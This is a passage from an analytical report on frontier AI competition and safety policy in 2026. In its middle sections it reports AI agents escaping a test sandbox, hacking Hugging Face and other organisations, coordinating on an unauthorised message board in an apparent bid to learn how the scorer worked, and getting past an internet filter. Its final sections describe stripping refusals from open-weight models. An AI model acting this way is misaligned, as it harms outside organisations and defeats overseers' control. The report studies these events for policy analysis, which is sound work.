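| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
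| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The small changes in grade are easy to overinterpret. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use to this edition, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean that a company became less careful. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

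The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited competitors. This is the index's most direct evidence for the racing claim, and anyone can check it against the companies' published policies. The grades are less reliable as evidence of safety investment. The institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it can't verify what companies report. Two indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, but neither shows how well the company tests its models.

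All nine companies compete, yet their safety scores range from 0.33 to 2.66, so competition can't be the only influence on safety. The companies trailing the leaders scored lowest, which would fit a tendency for laggards to cut corners. But many of them also have less money, and four of the five lowest-ranked did not answer the survey, which could help explain their low scores. Meta improved even though it trails the top three.

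### Was competition the cause?

The clearest case is Anthropic's change to its promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The text of the new policy is better evidence than this statement, because a company can choose a flattering explanation. Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model if it has a clear lead, but makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind. Its costs and its beliefs about the danger could be the same in both situations, so the difference in what it promises comes from the rival. This doesn't establish how Anthropic would act in either situation.

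Anthropic was also responding to a situation it expected, much as the biologists in Hill and Stein's study hurried because they feared a rival. Competition could therefore lead a developer to weaken a promise even if no competitor had yet overtaken it.

Difficulty in measuring capabilities probably contributed to the policy change. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky's view that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. An unclear test makes a false alarm more likely, and a false alarm does more harm to a company with close competitors,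 so measurement difficulty and competition may have strengthened each other's effects.

Government pressure explains the change less well. The Defense Department wanted fewer limits on how it could use Anthropic's models, and Anthropic refused and lost business. Anthropic also did not claim that AI had turned out to be less dangerous. It had made that kind of argument in October 2024, when it decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and operate independently did not require stronger safeguards. In 2026 it kept demanding precautions for the whole industry but changed its view of what one company could achieve by stopping.

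OpenAI's 2025 clause also makes competition a reason to lower a standard, though it wouldn't affect any safeguards until the company invoked it. Testers directly linked the reported cuts in testing time to competition, but there is no such direct link in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and xAI's coding model. In each dispute, a company released a model despite doubts about whether it had met its own rules, but a company without rivals might also do this to get revenue sooner.

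In August 2026, an incident and a more dangerous model prompted OpenAI to increase its safety work in the middle of a race, which took a substantial amount of computing power. This is evidence against the claim that competition always reduces safety work. It doesn't show how much safety work OpenAI would have done without rivals, or whether it would have acted before the incident.

### Safety that customers pay for

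Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has pushed companies towards safer models. He writes that the pressure to release models also gives developers strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, the work of making a system pursue the aims its developers intend. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that audits other models. It puts a model through realistic conversations meant to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour, and a separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has said that this gave his team its first measure of alignment that it could work to improve.

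Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while their models became more capable. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people learn what is safe largely through trial and error. On that view, stopping development would also stop that learning. Rinehart concedes that xAI is "a different story altogether", and that the trend is not guaranteed to continue in much more capable systems.

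The fall in scores is good news, but competition may not have caused it. xAI faced the same market without making the same progress, and the other companies might have built auditing tools anyway. Scores can also become less informative if developers train towards them and models learn to recognise the test. Anthropic cites this possibility as a reason it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its recommended standard against sabotage by AI systems.

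Customers have reasons to pay for some of the qualities that Petri measures, such as honesty, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. Anthropic has still kept working on such safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met, almost three months early, a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The same month, Anthropic set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

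The public sometimes rewards caution too. Axios notes that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company defied the Defense Department. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose in November 2026 on the news that it was delaying a model. Both decisions made headlines, but customers and investors can't reward or punish a company for adding or skipping a month of testing if they never hear about it.

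## The attempts of 2026 to slow development together

Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause because it expected less careful rivals to continue anyway. Between July and December 2026, developers, their employees and several governments looked for ways to slow down together. A few companies stopped or delayed some of their work. Most of the rest was essays, letters and proposals, which were easy to publish and not binding on anyone.

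### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. Several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful research prototype, found a way out. According to Inc. Russia, they then got into Hugging Face's systems by exploiting a chain of security flaws and using stolen login details. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

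METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents (copies of models working without step-by-step human direction) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the attack.

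The break-in did little damage, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

OpenAI's rivals had similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August, Meta reported a break-in by its Muse model. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

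Tan suggested that a limited disaster could speed up the race, since each side may become more eager to beat a rival it trusts less. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, first responded to these incidents by stopping some of their work. Both companies' own models had broken into other organisations, so neither could easily conclude that only its rivals were dangerous.

### The first pauses and the employees' letter

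OpenAI stopped training one of the models involved while it strengthened its test environment. In August it put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The company was still able to begin releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

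For several weeks, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It also halted cybersecurity tests by outside firms, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Both companies had a reason to stop that had little to do with the race. Their agents had attacked other people's systems, and carrying on unchanged could have led to another attack. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will accept some delay after an accident, but weaker evidence that it would accept one to prevent an accident that hasn't happened.

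In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. The letter asks the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Inc. Russia counts 1,178 signatories, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter. Those two companies could back it without changing their training schedules, because it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

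Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among the AI leaders who supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. In 2023 he had criticised a letter calling for a six-month pause. He said on a podcast in July 2026 that the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that would neither let the largest developers shut out competitors nor look like collusion. Collusion is also a legal problem, since American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.

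### September: a plan, a longer stop and an accord

By September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff at a meeting that the company might slow down, perhaps alongside other labs, though some of them might refuse. The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports this, citing unnamed people who knew of the meeting. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry agreed on shared safety standards.

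Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling capable models from the weak ones they had then. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers had current models to study.

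His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

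Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei writes that the evaluators have since begun work. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk posted only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Altman's promise is the clearest case in these months of a company following a rival's lead. It concerned the least demanding of the three steps, since an evaluator can watch a training run without slowing it down. Letting outsiders in is still somewhat risky for a company, because they may see trade secrets and report embarrassing failures. But Fudenberg and Koh argue that evaluators could make a later agreement on speed easier to keep.

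Amodei believes that companies often copy each other's good practices, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have told them. This is his own account of a process that benefits his company's reputation, but competition for scarce researchers could well have the effect he describes. It would work best for practices that attract recruits without burdening the company much.

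Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his own company's delay of a Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can delay a dangerous model without wanting a common rule, but it has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

OpenAI stopped work again later in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over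 the summer.

By 28 September OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because its researchers had raised concerns about the model. It did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, but a company that shelves a finished model loses sales and lets customers try a competitor's. Of all the steps companies took in these months, OpenAI's second pause and the shelved release probably cost the most. They did not stop its closest rival, Anthropic, from releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to pause.

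On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft did not sign. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the terms cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but he also vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The signatories therefore accepted some expense and scrutiny but did not agree to any delay.

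### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was already taking and proposed a law that would go further. The law's speed limit was a new proposal, but he had already asked for compulsory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

| Subject | What Anthropic is doing | What Amodei wants the law to require |
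|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Starting in January instead of November | Regulators could block unsafe training |
| Using a new model to improve its successors | Waiting 14 days | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Outside checks | Working with embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators, and tests by agencies or licensed bodies |
| Release | Holding back general release of new frontier models | Regulators could block a release |

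Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if the work wasn't good enough by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company also put off full internal use of one frontier model.

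Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. But the delay may hurt Anthropic less than its length suggests, because staff can use the time to prepare the training run, and the company's chips can serve customers or run other experiments.

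WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks of the year completely would still be moving much faster than before, because the remaining 46 weeks would achieve what used to take about 92.

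The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The post also points out that the company had mentioned the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale. That makes the delay easier to believe, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it also means the November announcement made an old decision look new. Embedded evaluators could confirm when training starts, if they are allowed to publish what they find.

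The 14-day wait, another small step, applies to each new model that advances the frontier but exempts safety research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the capability level he fears.

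Six of Anthropic's 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks. Six of the proposed law's waits, at 60 to 90 days each, would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei wanted in September. So the law might give safety researchers roughly the time he thinks they need, while Anthropic's rule would not. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could continue to use the previous model during each wait. Faster progress could shorten the time between generations, and a fixed wait would then take up a larger share of it.

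### A limit on capability instead of speed

OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's memo on the same day as Amodei's essay, so neither was a response to the other. Amodei wants to limit how quickly AI improves, while Altman and Brockman propose limiting how far it may exceed human ability. Their limit could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. This proposal resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

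Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, among other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. In general, the score is exp(−*L*), where *L* is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the correct pieces.

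Comparing developers this way would require using the same text and dividing it into pieces the same way. Perplexity could also miss some of the danger, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the other tests would matter a great deal. At the first threshold, OpenAI would ask whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which is closely related to what went wrong in July.

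The proposal builds on an essay Pachocki published on 22 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

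OpenAI proposed a limit and also published its models' perplexity over time, which it considers commercially sensitive. Rivals can use the figures to judge how far ahead it is. The 2013 race model suggests that knowing this can be risky without an agreement, but developers couldn't keep to a common threshold without a common way of measuring it.

### New models and new money

The companies kept releasing models while they discussed slowing down. Anthropic followed Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development Amodei wants to slow. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind,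 discussed the pace of progress with the British prime minister on 28 November, but Google's releases give little sign that it was following OpenAI's or Anthropic's restraint.

Spending on computers continued to grow. In July Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. Outlook India reports that xAI, whose leader briefly endorsed Amodei's first essay, had raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and develop AI. A company can use additional chips to serve customers instead of training models faster, but having them makes it more expensive to leave training plans on hold.

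OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially earlier in the year to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The shares rose 15.9% eleven days later, when Amodei announced the delay.

The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Still, it is hard to argue that investors saw six weeks as a serious loss.

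In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list many unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning doesn't indicate how large the loss might be. But it shows that Anthropic's management believes caution can put the company at a competitive disadvantage, as the racing claim assumes.

Amodei gave a more concrete estimate in October, when he wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. That earlier delay was longer than the one in November, and it affected a finished product. Like OpenAI's estimate of its own loss, Amodei's comes from a company that wants credit for the sacrifice.

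### Would the rules protect large companies?

Critics suspect that leading developers want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say about the danger.

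A rule can protect large companies even if its supporters are sincere, so their sincerity doesn't fully rebut the charge. Altman partly accepted this in July, when he said that much of the concern about safety was justified, but that some people might be using real risks, consciously or not, to argue for concentrating control in a few companies. Around the same time Dean Ball, who leads strategic forecasting at OpenAI, said that open-weight models such as China's Kimi K3 could undermine the leading labs' business. A company that would lose money to free models has a commercial reason to call them dangerous, in addition to any concern about safety.

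Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's second essay. He argued that regulation for companies that can afford large legal teams would let them write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also asked who would control the officials with the power to stop an AI system.

This objection applies more strongly to some parts of the proposal than to others. Compulsory tests and licensed auditors cost a large company a tiny share of its revenue, while a newcomer trying to train its first frontier model might struggle to pay for them. The waiting period, by contrast, most burdens companies whose new models do much of their research, which today means the leaders. A small firm that builds products on someone else's model would hardly notice it.

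Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against the charge, since a company that wanted only protection from competitors would have no reason to delay its own model first. Such a company might still accept a six-week delay in return for a law that kept rivals out for years. A better test would be whether the companies support rules that hurt them, such as long waits for the leading company or public payment for smaller firms' audits. In July, OpenAI opposed direct government regulation of models and wanted independent industry bodies to check them. By 9 September it was calling for compulsory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

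### Talks with China and a British proposal

A national law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not a Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind them. On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the agreement. The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

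A hotline can prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks could help each country judge how seriously the other takes the danger, but neither limits what a developer may train. Amodei welcomed the hotline but wants the United States to keep its restrictions on exports to China. He rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. China might be less willing to accept a common limit if the United States were also trying to preserve its lead.

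Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a wider agreement on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact": people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public. Burnham also asked companies to be open with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, but he did not announce a law requiring it.

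The institute had written to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though this was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

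Burnham hopes the group's leaders will agree on the compact at their summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could become able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that will end in September 2027, two months before the summit.

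## How outsiders obtain capable models: download, copying and theft

An agreement like the Manchester Compact could bind the developers that joined it, but not someone who already has a capable model on their own computer. That person most likely downloaded an open-weight model. The danger depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026.

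### The lag on cyber tasks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The hardest tasks usually require someone with at least ten years' experience. AISI calculated each open-weight model's lag by finding the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between their release dates.

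GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, in February. V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when new. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open-weight model. For models released between January and September 2025, its internal tests had given 6 to 10 months.

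AISI trusts the network results less than those from the short tasks, because it has only a few such networks and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill. Also, nobody was defending the networks. But AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so their scores may slightly understate their capability.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts don't help with a step that V4-Pro can never complete.

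Newer open-weight models soon did better. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British institute tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average.

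In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than five months later, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which loses business to cheap open-weight models, but they also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

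In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives GLM-5.3 a longer lag, using an index of cyber ability from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, instead measured how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's results alongside a lag for open models.

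| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All abilities tested | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |

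Lyptus also found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A downloaded model that is 5.7 months behind the best closed model can therefore handle tasks about half as long. If the length doubled every four months, the same lag would limit the downloaded model to tasks a little over a third as long. So the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same or shrinks.

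The cyber results cannot be carried over to biology or other dangerous subjects, as AISI warns. CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 differ by two months. A model's lag can vary by subject partly because developers choose which skills to train. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The model's lag in cyber could therefore shrink while its lag in biology stays the same.

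### Having the weights and being able to run them

Anyone with enough disk space can download a large model, but few people own a computer that can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take ten Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold a model about 1% of that size.

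Most people don't own the hardware needed to run the largest models, but this is a weak barrier to misuse because anyone can rent machines by the hour or pay a hosting company per request. A company that only rents out machines sees much less of what its customers do than one that hosts the model for them.

Dangerous skills can also appear in smaller models. Z.ai published a 320-billion-parameter version called GLM-5.3-Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so two of the same chips could hold a compressed copy. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave this version public information about two known flaws, one in Chrome, and it combined the flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost about $20.

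### Why safeguards don't survive a download

A hosted model is protected by monitoring, account bans and a separate program that screens requests and answers, but a downloaded copy comes with none of these.

A copied model still refuses dangerous requests, because the developer trained those refusals into the weights. But anyone who holds the weights can change them. A model's tendency to refuse a task is also fairly separate from its ability to do it, so a user can weaken the refusals without losing much of the ability. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 and that the model kept most of its normal abilities.

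People without much expertise can now make such changes. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common technique, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The count leaves out private copies and models altered in other ways. It is also a poor measure of how many dangerous models exist, since many people may have altered the same original and small models are the easiest to alter.

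Some recent models needed little or no alteration. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the refusals of two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix such weaknesses for every customer at once, but Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.3 that other people hold.

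A licence is no substitute for a safeguard. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3's weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. That may influence a company that fears a lawsuit, but it will do little to deter a criminal who is already breaking the law.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that publishes weights can instead try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous skill. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking material had got into two stages of training, one that used large collections of text and one in which the model practised tasks by trial and error. It removed the material from both stages but kept general programming.

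On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version trained without the filtering scored 90.5% and the filtered version scored 81.0%. The filtered model failed twice as much of the test but still scored about nine tenths as high. It also outperformed its predecessor, according to The Indian Express, so on these figures filtering slowed the growth of the model's hacking skill but did not reverse it. The newspaper adds that nobody had independently verified the results.

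The gap might matter more than it looks if the lost tasks were the hardest ones, and less if they were a random selection. Moonshot gave only the two totals, which don't show which tasks were lost.

Filtering training data should be harder to undo than refusal training. Refusal training leaves the skill in the model, whereas an outsider who wants a skill that was filtered out has to train the model in it, which takes suitable data, chips and know-how. That could stop a lone individual, though probably not a state. But hacking depends heavily on understanding code, and a model that programs well will find some flaws even if its training data included nothing about attacks. Filtering may work better where the danger lies in specialised facts that ordinary users seldom need, as in parts of biology.

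Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is lenient, because an open-weight model as good at hacking as the best closed one would meet it.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, companies would be banned from exporting AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading defences or copying itself. They would need a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models if those models had at least 2 trillion parameters, were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or ranked in the world's top ten.

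No Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. Four recent models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters, but a developer could avoid that limit by making its next model slightly smaller. The top-ten rule is harder to avoid because officials could use rankings of performance, usage, safety and other qualities.

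China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent non-state actors and others from using the technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. This is a warning about outsiders from the government of a country that produces many of the best open-weight models. ChinaTalk sees a second purpose, protecting Chinese companies' intellectual property.

The draft rule would exempt technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish models before the rule takes effect. Exports of open-source AI could receive automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. If officials approve almost every release this way, the rule would mostly create a record of what companies have published.

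Companies nevertheless changed what they released. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. The draft probably influenced those decisions, but it can't fully explain Moonshot's decision to filter its model. Moonshot announced that model about a week after the draft appeared, and must have done the filtering earlier, during training.

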